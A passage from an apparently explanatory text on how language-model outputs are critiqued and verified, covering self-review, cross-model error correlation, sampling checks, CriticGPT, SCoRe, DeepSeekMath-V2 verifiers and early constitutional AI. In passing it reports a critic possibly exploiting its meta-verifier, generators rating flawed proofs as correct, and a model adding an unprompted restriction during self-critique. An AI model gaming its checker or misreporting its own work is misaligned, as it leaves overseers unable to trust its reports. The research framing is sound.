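This harmful kind may have little to do with authorship. If a model's weights make a false answer look likely, the model will tend both to write that answer and to approve it when someone else writes it. Hiding the author's name would then remove only part of the problem.

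Models don't seem to resist corrections to their own text, at least for simple instructions. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), Guey and Bougault had four mid-tier models write texts under instructions such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program confirmed that a draft broke an instruction and that a small edit fixed it. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same conversation, and a model from another family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

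Authors rejected 15.3% of these good edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. With only 85 drafts, the difference could easily be due to chance. It also depends on how strict the other models were, since their rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%. A better test would use the same model in both roles, in separate sessions. Still, only one of the authors' 39 rejections was based on preferring the original. In nearly all the others, the author objected to a fault in the edit, such as breaking a limerick's rhyme scheme. Together with the results of Tyen and colleagues, this suggests that models have more trouble finding errors than accepting corrections.

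### What a lower catch rate does to the check

The critic in the earlier example checked 100 claims, 20 of them false, and flagged 60% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. Suppose that when it wrote the claims itself, it catches only 30% of the false ones, half its earlier rate, and still flags 10% of the true ones.

| | Someone else's claims | Its own claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 12 | 6 |
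| True claims flagged | 8 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 43% |
| False claims among those that pass | 8 of 80 (10%) | 14 of 86 (16%) |

There are now 6 correct flags and 8 false alarms. A program that rewrote every flagged claim could fix at most 6 errors and might introduce errors into 8 correct claims. Discarding the flagged claims would still help a little, because 16% of the remaining claims would be wrong, compared with 20% of the full set.

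### A fresh session

The easiest way to make a check more independent is to start a new conversation, paste in only the answer, and ask for a review. Tsui found that models correct more errors when the answer is in the user's message, and the new conversation also leaves out the reasoning that led to any mistake.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 code samples, tutorials and talks written by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them under four conditions. The table gives percentages averaged over reviews.

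| What the reviewer saw | Precision | Planted errors found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, text only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

The new session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but not clearly better than a single same-session review. Song had first reported a clear advantage over the single review too, but that came from the first of three runs and disappeared in the average. The average leaves out one same-session run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. If that run is included, the advantage becomes significant again. It is therefore unclear whether a fresh session beats a single same-session review, though using one takes almost no extra effort.

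All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors. Their precision may be higher than measured, because Song's program counted every finding that didn't match a planted error as a false alarm, including any real faults already in the text.

A fresh session still uses the same weights, so the reviewer has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the answer. A reviewer that sees only the answer also can't check whether it does what the user asked for.

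### A different model

Another model has different weights, and often different training data, but it may still make similar errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

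Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Someone who picks the two best models available will therefore probably get less independence than they would expect from the different names.

Some of this agreement comes from flawed test questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found such cases among 160 questions that all 37 of its models had supposedly answered wrongly.

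#### How much shared errors matter

For a check, the important quantity is how often both models accept the same false claim. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call this false agreement. If the models accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate is

false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

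The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance. The second is the extra overlap that arises because the same claims are hard for the models.

Suppose two critics each miss 40% of false claims, as in the 100-claims example. The formula becomes 16% + *ρ* × 24%. One critic alone misses 8 of the 20 false claims. The next table shows how many both critics miss.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept |
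|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 3.2 |
| 0.26 | 4.4 |
| 0.36 | 4.9 |
| 1 (identical) | 8 |

The two middle values are averages from Gorbett and colleagues, who tested 15 open-weight models on five sets of claims. The correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. At these values, adding the second critic catches about three more false claims, but choosing it from another family accounts for only half a claim of that gain.

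Direct measurements used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, two models of the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two models of different families both accepted 8.9%. With another type, the different-family pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4% for same-family pairs. A model's own error rate matters more than its family, so it makes sense to consider accuracy before family when choosing a critic.

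A second critic also adds false alarms. If a flag from either critic is enough to flag a claim, and their false alarms also have a correlation of 0.26, the number of false alarms rises from 8 to about 13.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model is asked separately about two opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. Suppose two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true one. The test detects those 6. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which can't be distinguished from both being right without knowing the answer. The test therefore gives a minimum for shared error, and a model that rarely contradicts itself can pass it while being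 wrong.

#### Reviews by another model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had three other models review the same 30 texts. A single review by GPT-5.4 had an F1 of 32%, not significantly different from the 29% for Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored 24% to 27%.

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two Claude reviews found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews found nearly as many as the mixed pair (76 against 82, on the 29 texts where every review succeeded). So some of the gain probably comes from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, and it is hard to tell how much comes from using two different models. These counts are from a good run; across all runs, mixed pairs found 45% to 57% of the errors and Claude pairs found 30% to 43%.

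Using a different model as the reviewer introduces some new false alarms. By a rough keyword count, about 9% of the false alarms in cross-model reviews came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. Most of these were claims that one of the generator's features or tools didn't exist. The same problem is likely when an older model checks a newer one's account of recent events.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tracked how review affected the final answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. A reviewer then accepted or rejected each solution, and Gemini revised the rejected ones once.

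| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Right solutions rejected | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

The model reviewing itself had the highest catch rate, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that models are lenient about their own work. But it also raised false alarms, rejecting 18 of its own correct solutions. This did little harm only because it gave the same answer again in 15 of those cases. In the other three, it changed to a wrong answer.

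gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, caught fewer errors but was right in 27 of its 28 rejections. None of the right answers were lost, and the gain of 12 over no review is significant. The difference between 58 and 64 isn't. Tanveer used one reviewer from each family, so the experiment can't separate being different from being better at judging these problems. Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of them, doubled the number of tokens and changed nothing.

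#### Adding more models

If one other model helps a little, several might help more, but shared errors limit this too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The ground truth was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent judges among *k* judges, when the average correlation between their errors is *φ*, is

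*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*).

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new ones are less correlated. When all nine gave the same verdict, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges would almost always have been right. The full panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%.

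A larger pool of models can still leave some questions that none of them answers correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). Any procedure that picks one of their answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right on at most 94.8%. These figures are uncertain because they rest on only 17 failures, and some of those problems could be faulty.

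A different model can check the answer, but the two models probably have a lot in common. Disagreement between them is a good reason to look more closely, while agreement is weaker evidence, especially about popular misconceptions and obscure facts, where both may have learned from the same pages.

### Checking single claims

Another approach keeps the same model but changes what it has to do. A paragraph with ten claims is hard to judge as a whole, and a false date can hide between true sentences. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) splits the work into four steps:

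1. The model writes a draft.
2. It reads the draft and lists questions that would test its facts.
3. It answers the questions and compares the answers with the draft.
4. It writes a final version that takes account of any discrepancies.

The important choice is how the model answers the questions in step 3. In the joint version, it writes the questions and answers together, in a prompt that contains the draft, so it can copy the draft's mistakes. In the factored version, it answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft. If the draft gives a politician's birthplace as New York, the prompt includes only a question about where that person was born. This helps when a model gets a fact right when asked about it separately but wrong in a long list. The factored version takes more model calls, since ten questions need ten calls in addition to those for the draft, the plan and the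 final version.

The wording of the questions also affects independence. "Was she born in New York?" repeats the claim in the prompt and invites agreement, while "Where was she born?" doesn't.

The verdict still depends on the model's own knowledge. According to *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the method can confirm wrong answers when it has no outside data, particularly in specialised fields such as engineering. If the model has the wrong figure for a material's strength, asking it a separate question will probably produce the same figure.

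Splitting can also lose meaning. A careless split of "The company lost money because it moved its factory" gives two claims, that the company lost money and that it moved its factory. Both may be true even if the move didn't cause the loss, and no question tests whether it did. A claim such as "He resigned the following year" can't be checked on its own unless the split adds who he is and which year it was.

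Asking more questions also creates more chances for false alarms. When Tyen and colleagues had models judge each step of a solution separately, the models did considerably worse on error-free solutions than when they judged the whole solution at once. If a critic wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and does so independently for each claim, an answer with 20 true claims has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

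### Sampling several answers

When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for the same person, anyone who saw all three could tell that it was guessing. *SelfCheckGPT* (2023) automates this comparison by sending the same prompt to the model several more times and checking each sentence of the original answer against the new answers. A sentence that the new answers support is probably correct, and one that they contradict or never mention is suspect. The method doesn't need a database or access to the model's probabilities, so it works with any chatbot.

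*Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) describes how the program can compare an answer with the samples by measuring overlap in wording or meaning, or by checking whether the samples lead to the same reply to a question. The best version prompts a language model to judge whether each sample supports each sentence. For an answer of ten sentences and 20 samples, this takes 20 calls to produce the samples and 200 to compare them. The tests used 238 passages by GPT-3, mostly about individual people. Biographies contain many names and dates, on which guesses differ visibly, so the method may work less well on other subjects.

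Semantic entropy, a measure that Farquhar and colleagues used in 2024 to detect unreliable answers, puts a number on the variation. The program samples several answers to one question and groups those with the same meaning, so that "3 July" and "the third of July" count as one answer. If group *c* contains a share *p*(*c*) of the answers, the entropy in its simplest form is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) × log₂ *p*(*c*).

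Three different birthdays in three attempts give log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Three identical ones give zero.

This check measures the model's uncertainty, not whether its answer is wrong. If DeepSeek-V3 had answered 3 July every time, the entropy would have been zero and the date would still have been false. Such errors are probably common. Kim and colleagues found that even different models often settle on the same wrong answer, so repeated samples from one model will agree on it at least as often. Answers can also vary without being wrong. A model asked for an example of a politician born in New York has hundreds of right answers to choose from, so it could name a different person in each sample and be right every time.

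Sampling therefore works best on arbitrary facts that a model has learned only partly or not at all. It can't detect a misconception that the model has learned well. Majority vote has the same limitation, because it selects the most common answer whether or not it is true.

### Evidence from outside the model

All the methods so far depend on what some model has learned. A critic that runs a program or reads a source can catch errors that no model would notice on its own. In CRITIC, a method Gou and colleagues published in 2024, a model checks its answer with tools such as a code interpreter or a search engine, uses the results to write a critique, and revises the answer. Kamoi and colleagues also list proof assistants, programs for symbolic logic, Wikipedia and other collections of text as sources of feedback.

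Checking a model's arithmetic with a calculator can't reveal an error in how the model set up the problem. When GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent guests twice in the gift-bag problem, a calculator would have confirmed that 16 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 2 is 18.

Running a program shows what it does on the cases tested. Suppose a function treats every year divisible by four as a leap year. It passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but fails for 1900, which wasn't a leap year. If the model that wrote the function also writes the tests, it may omit 1900 for the same reason it got the rule wrong. Tests are more independent when another person or model writes them from the original request without seeing the code.

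A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and the stated assumptions. This is about as strong as a check can be, but it applies only to the formal statement, so someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original claim. A model can leave out a condition, or add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial, and the checker will still accept the proof.

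#### Claim-by-claim checking with search

Most claims in ordinary prose have no answer that a program can calculate, so the outside evidence has to come from documents. A typical check goes as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into single claims.
2. It rewrites each one so that it makes sense alone, with full names and dates.
3. It searches for each claim, on the web or in a chosen collection.
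4. It compares the claim with the passages it finds and marks it as supported, contradicted or undecided.
5. A person or model corrects or removes the claims that failed.

For the invented birthdays, this is an improvement over all the methods above. The model only has to find a page that gives the date and read it correctly, rather than recall the date itself. The verdict depends on the source and the model's reading of it, and a user who gets a link and a quoted passage can check both.

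Sources can be wrong, out of date, or about another person with the same name. Like models, they can also share errors. If five websites copied a false date from one article, finding all five is no better evidence than finding one, and a page that a language model wrote may repeat the error being checked. If the generator searched before answering and relied on a bad page, a critic that finds the same page will approve the claim. It helps to have the critic look for the original document, or at least for a source the generator didn't use.

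A model still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim. This is nearly the same task as in Kohli's experiment, where individual judges disagreed with the majority of people on 28% to 36% of the items. Many of those items were ambiguous enough to divide the human readers, so the rate for a plain date or name should be much lower. Claims that need a qualification are harder to check. If a study found an effect in mice and the answer mentions only "an effect", the model may mistake a passage about the study for support.

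Many searches find nothing that settles the claim. Marking all these claims false would wrongly flag many obscure but true statements, and passing them would let through the invented facts the check was meant to catch. A separate "undecided" label avoids both mistakes, provided someone reviews those claims afterwards.

In a fair test of this method, the generator can search too. A model that searches only when checking will usually do better than one that answers from memory, but searching before writing the answer might bring much of the same improvement.

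## Training critics and giving their findings to a reviewer

A general-purpose model prompted to find faults tends to miss many and to report some that don't exist. Developers can train a model to criticise more accurately, and a person can check its findings before anyone acts on them.

### Where the training examples come from

To train a critic, developers need answers whose faults they already know. They can pay people to critique real answers, but people only write down the faults they notice. They can have people insert errors into good answers, so they know exactly what the critic should find, but these errors may differ from the ones models make. They can also use problems with known results, such as those in an answer key. Scoring is then easy, but the key only shows that an answer is wrong, not where the fault is.

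The simplest way to train a critic is to have it imitate human critiques. With reinforcement learning, developers have to choose what to reward. If they reward only the faults caught, the critic will learn to flag everything, so they also need to penalise false alarms. They can have raters mark down critiques with invented faults, include correct answers in the training set and penalise the critic for rejecting them, or use another model to check whether each reported fault is real.

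### Critiques of summaries

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) describes models that OpenAI trained to imitate human critiques of summaries. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game. The same model learned to write summaries, judge whether a summary had a flaw, describe the flaw, and judge whether a critique was helpful.

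Paid labellers then wrote as many criticisms of each summary as they could. Some of them also saw eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt or edit. Labellers with this help found about 50% more flaws and took only a little longer. When the model had written the summary, labellers found something to criticise in 78% of cases with help and 54% without.

Some of those extra criticisms could have been wrong. To test this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, record the flaw they had planted, and judge the labellers' critiques. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the critiques made with help to be valid, and 73% of those made without. Labellers wrote more critiques with help, so valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and invalid ones from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

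Saunders and colleagues also measured the gap between the flaws a model can detect and the flaws it describes. They sampled two answers to a question and selected one using the model's estimate of whether each was flawed. They then repeated the selection using the model's written critiques, after people judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was. If the estimate selects better answers, it contains information that the critiques leave out.

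The estimate did better on summaries and SAT problems, while the critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap was about the same for larger models. But the estimate may rely on clues that aren't faults, such as the writing style of a labeller whose summaries are often poor. The gap is therefore an upper estimate of the real faults that the critic detects but doesn't report.

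### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used reinforcement learning to train a model, CriticGPT, to critique code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's Python answers and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were asked to choose bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then rated several critiques of the altered code. According to OpenAI's announcement of CriticGPT, contractors could easily tell whether a critique had caught a bug they had inserted themselves.

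A reward model learned to predict these ratings, and reinforcement learning trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The instructions told raters to favour accurate, complete and concise critiques. When CriticGPT reviews code, a program generates 28 possible critiques and picks the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + *k* × number of passages criticised.

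A higher *k* produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms.

CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example. McAleese and colleagues estimate that a model without critique training would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to match CriticGPT's catch rate. They also trained classifiers to detect altered code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Here, writing critiques revealed faults that a verdict alone missed, which was the reverse of the result for summaries.

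They also compared people, CriticGPT and the two together on bugs that ChatGPT had made itself and a person had already found.

| | Completeness of critiques | Invented faults and nitpicks | Preferred to a person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest | – |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most | 62.8% |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT | In between | 60.4% |

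The difference between the two preference rates is within the margin of error. People working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they contributed mostly by removing false alarms.

McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not code, that one person had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The critic made finding bad answers much more efficient, but about three quarters of its reports did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

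The critic didn't significantly help contractors on difficult programming-contest problems. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions passed the tests, and they couldn't run the code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find ones that passed, while the critic reviewed each one only once.

### Learning to correct over two attempts

A model can also learn to revise its own answers without writing a separate critique. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first tried ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of successful corrections. The table gives results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 mathematics problems, as percentages of all problems.

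| Training | Right at first | Right after revision | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| Its own successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| The same, plus pairs of right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

Fine-tuning failed for two reasons. First, the training examples contained the original model's errors, but training changed which errors the model made. It got better at correcting the old errors but worse at correcting its new ones. Second, the model could do well on the examples by giving its best answer immediately and leaving it unchanged. In the fourth row, it never corrected a wrong answer or spoiled a right one.

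SCoRe, their reinforcement learning method, has the model practise on its own current answers. In its first stage, training rewards a correct second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to what the original model would have written. This prevents the model from simply moving all the improvement into the first attempt. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

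bonus = *α* × (second result − first result),

where a correct result counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Correcting a wrong answer earns *α*, spoiling a right one loses *α*, and leaving the result unchanged earns no bonus.

The recovery rate rose from about 10% to 14.5%, while the harm rate fell from 30% to 2.3%, so most of the improvement came from the model learning not to change correct answers. By the break-even formula, the untrained model gained from revision only if its initial accuracy was below about 24%. After SCoRe, that limit was about 86%.

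Part of SCoRe's final score comes from better first answers. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model only to answer, it reached 61.8% without revision, and SCoRe's accuracy after its second attempt was only 2.6 points higher. A majority vote over 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Generating 16 solutions, revising each once and then voting raised it by 10.5 points with the same total number of solutions. SCoRe needs an answer key in training, but the trained model can revise without one.

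### Checking whether the criticisms are real

An answer key can't show whether a proof is sound, since a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a critic for proofs, which they call a verifier, and another model to check its criticisms, which they call a meta-verifier. The training works as follows:

1. A model writes proofs for problems from a set of 17,503 contest problems. Mathematicians score a sample of them as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
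2. The critic learns to list a proof's faults and give it a score. Its reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* is the mathematicians' score and *s*′ is the critic's.
3. Mathematicians score the critic's analyses, checking whether the faults exist and justify its score. The meta-verifier learns to predict these judgements.
4. The critic trains again, with its reward multiplied by the meta-verifier's score.
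5. A generator learns to write proofs that the critic scores highly.
6. The better generator writes proofs whose faults are harder to find. These become new training examples for the critic, and the cycle repeats.

Step 3 is necessary because the reward in step 2 depends only on the score. If a proof has a fatal gap in its third line, the critic could give it 0 for an imaginary error in the seventh and still get the full reward. Multiplying by the meta-verifier's score removes that reward if the meta-verifier detects that the error is imaginary. The average quality of the critic's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. However, the meta-verifier measured this quality, so some of the rise may come from the critic learning to exploit the meta-verifier's mistakes.

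The generator also has to criticise its own proof. Its reward, provided it uses the required format, is

0.76 × (critic's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (meta-verifier's score for its self-critique).

With a perfect meta-verifier score wherever the self-critique is accurate, the rewards are as follows.

| Proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 |
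| Complete | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

The generator therefore receives a higher reward for reporting a fault than for denying it, and the highest reward for fixing it. Without this training, the generator tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the critic easily found flaws in them.

In step 6, the critic analyses each new proof several times, and the meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault. If it confirms enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements. However, if the critic always misses a fault, the procedure will label that fault as correct reasoning, and the critic will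 then train on the mistake.

In the final tests, the model wrote 64 proofs per problem and checked each one 64 times. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping if one passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the model as solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. The proofs for all fully solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and on the others the model usually found real faults in its own proofs. These results are better evidence than the rise to 0.96 because the graders were outside the training loop, though the three contests had only 24 problems in total.

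Repeated revision can be risky for models without such training. Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona told Communications of the ACM that a model's bias towards its own output gets stronger with each round. Pan's team found that revision often improved the wording but not the substance.

### Code review in daily use

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code in isolation. By late 2025, OpenAI had an AI reviewer that could search a whole project and run its code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that this access helped GPT-5 catch more critical bugs with fewer false alarms. Further training made its comments more likely to be correct and important.

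The reviewer comments on 36% of the code changes that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, writes on its own. Authors change the code in response to 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people. These response rates are a rough guide to precision, because an author may act on a mistaken comment or ignore a correct one. They don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

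Trębacz and colleagues also tested the reviewer on known bugs with less computing time. It still found a large share of them, but its catch rate fell faster on code from Codex than on code from people. The reviewer and Codex use the same underlying model, so shared blind spots might explain the difference, but the two kinds of code may also differ in difficulty. The test can't measure how well the reviewer finds new bugs, because it contains only bugs that an earlier reviewer found and people confirmed.

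### Naming the right fault

A critic can reject a wrong answer for a wrong reason, which wastes the reviewer's time and may lead to a bad correction. To test for this, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked models to decide whether each answer was flawed and then explain what was wrong with it. Experts had already marked the flaws. GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising flawed answers to difficult science questions, but worse at explaining the flaws.

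The next table shows how often the best of the eight models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, named the fault that the experts had marked. Another model judged whether the tested model's description of the fault matched the experts' description.

| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 80.4% | 34.4% |
| US law | 81.9% | 58.7% |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% |
| Arguments about whether code is correct | 76.8% | 59.6% |
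| Arguments with the right verdict but wrong reasons | 40.1% | 26.4% |

The medical comparison uses one clinician, while the surgery figure comes from a majority vote of three. A reviewer may therefore be worse than the critic at finding faults, even in the reviewer's own field.

The task in the last row is close to the meta-verifier's job, since the argument's verdict on the code is correct but its reasons are faulty. Shao and colleagues consider checking reported faults easier than finding them. That seems right when a fault is specific, but these results suggest that explaining what is wrong with a criticism can be hard when its verdict is correct. The experts also disagreed often, so some of these items may be ambiguous.

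### When criticisms help a reviewer

Reviewers benefit most when they can confirm a criticism quickly. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should only open files inside a folder called /safedir. The function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass, which a programmer can confirm by trying /safedir2. A labeller can likewise check a criticism of a summary against the original text.

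People have more trouble when they can't judge the subject themselves. In *Confirmation Bias* (2026), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants estimated the probability of each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and researched online for about 20 minutes. The researchers warned participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time but not always. Half of them also got suggestions from GPT-4 about what to research.

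Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so accepting its answers without doing any research would have been about as accurate. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants in both groups still became more confident in its answer after their research, though less so than when it was right. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Recording their own estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer didn't prevent this increase.

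Poor suggestions may explain part of the result. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Unlike CriticGPT's comments, the suggestions also didn't name a particular fault, so the experiment doesn't show that specific criticisms fail. But it shows that more research can strengthen a mistaken belief when the reviewer doesn't know what would disprove it.

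When people do better with a model's help, careful checking may not be the reason either. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model answered factual questions better than the people or the model could alone. Participants did worse on questions they discussed with the model at greater length. This is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest, although harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. Trusting the model on unfamiliar questions can raise the average score without catching any of its errors, so a test of reviewers should report separately how they do when the model is wrong.

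### Setting the threshold

A critic's threshold is the lowest probability of being right at which it reports a finding. Trębacz and colleagues suggest comparing the expected benefit of reporting a finding with its expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the finding is right, *S* the cost saved if it is, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the further cost if it is a false alarm. The finding is worth reporting when

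*p* × *S* − *V* − (1 − *p*) × *F* > 0,

which rearranges to

*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose each finding takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10.

| Time saved by catching the fault | Report it if the probability is above |
|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Never worth reporting |
| 20 minutes | 50% |
| 60 minutes | 21% |
| 600 minutes | 2.5% |

It can be worth checking forty findings to catch one real, serious security bug. A spelling mistake in a private notebook may not be worth a comment even if the critic reports it with complete confidence.

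If a program rewrites every flagged claim without human review, *V* is close to zero, but *F* becomes the harm of spoiling a right answer. If that is as bad as leaving a wrong answer in place, the threshold is 50%. It should be higher if spoiling a right answer is worse, and lower if leaving a wrong one is worse.

The threshold applies to each additional finding, so the critic's average precision can be misleading. Suppose a strict setting gives 20 findings, 12 of them correct, and a looser setting gives 30, with 15 correct. Precision falls only from 60% to 50%, but just 3 of the 10 extra findings are correct. Using the figures in the table, the looser setting is worthwhile for faults that would waste an hour, but not for faults that would waste 20 minutes.

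A critic's stated confidence may not match how often it is right. A user can check this by grouping past findings by confidence and measuring what fraction of each group was real. If the critic gives no probabilities, the user can first ask for only critical faults, then broaden the instructions in steps until they ask for everything, and measure what fraction of the findings added at each step are real.

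The same critic may need different thresholds in training and in daily use. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms from automated checks during training, where catching errors matters most and no developer has to read each comment. For the reviewer that developers use, they accept some missed bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that raises too many. The formula treats each finding separately, so it leaves out this effect. When missed errors would do serious harm, a team can keep the threshold low and assign someone to examine the uncertain findings, so that other reviewers don't have to read them all.

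## Training a model against written principles (constitutional AI)

CriticGPT and DeepSeek's proof critic learned from people's judgements of particular answers, which are slow and expensive to collect. Constitutional AI replaces many of those judgements with a short list of written principles, which a model applies during training. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They trained a chatbot to avoid harmful answers without any human labels for harm, though people still judged which answers were helpful.

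### Revising answers under a principle

The first phase uses self-revision to produce training examples. Bai and colleagues started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would readily explain how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The procedure goes as follows:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harmful content.
2. A program draws one of 16 principles at random and has the model criticise its answer under that principle.
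3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism.
4. The program repeats steps 2 and 3 with newly drawn principles until it has four revisions.
5. The developers fine-tune a pretrained model on the prompts and revised answers, leaving out the critiques.

Suppose a user with a cold asks about taking antibiotics left over from last year, and the model replies that they will clear up the cold in a few days. When asked, under one of the principles, to explain how its answer may harm the user or others, the model might write that antibiotics don't work against the viruses that cause colds and can have side effects. It then revises the answer to advise against taking them. This corrects a false claim, but only because the model already knew the relevant fact and had failed to use it.

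The model's critiques of its own answers were often inaccurate or overstated. In one example, a user asked how to steal from a grocery store. The model removed the advice on stealing in its first revision, and in its second critique it called the new answer perfect. In its fourth critique, it objected that talk of illegality might be too intense for young children, although the user hadn't mentioned any. It therefore dropped the true statement that theft is illegal from the last revision.

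### Turning comparisons into a reward

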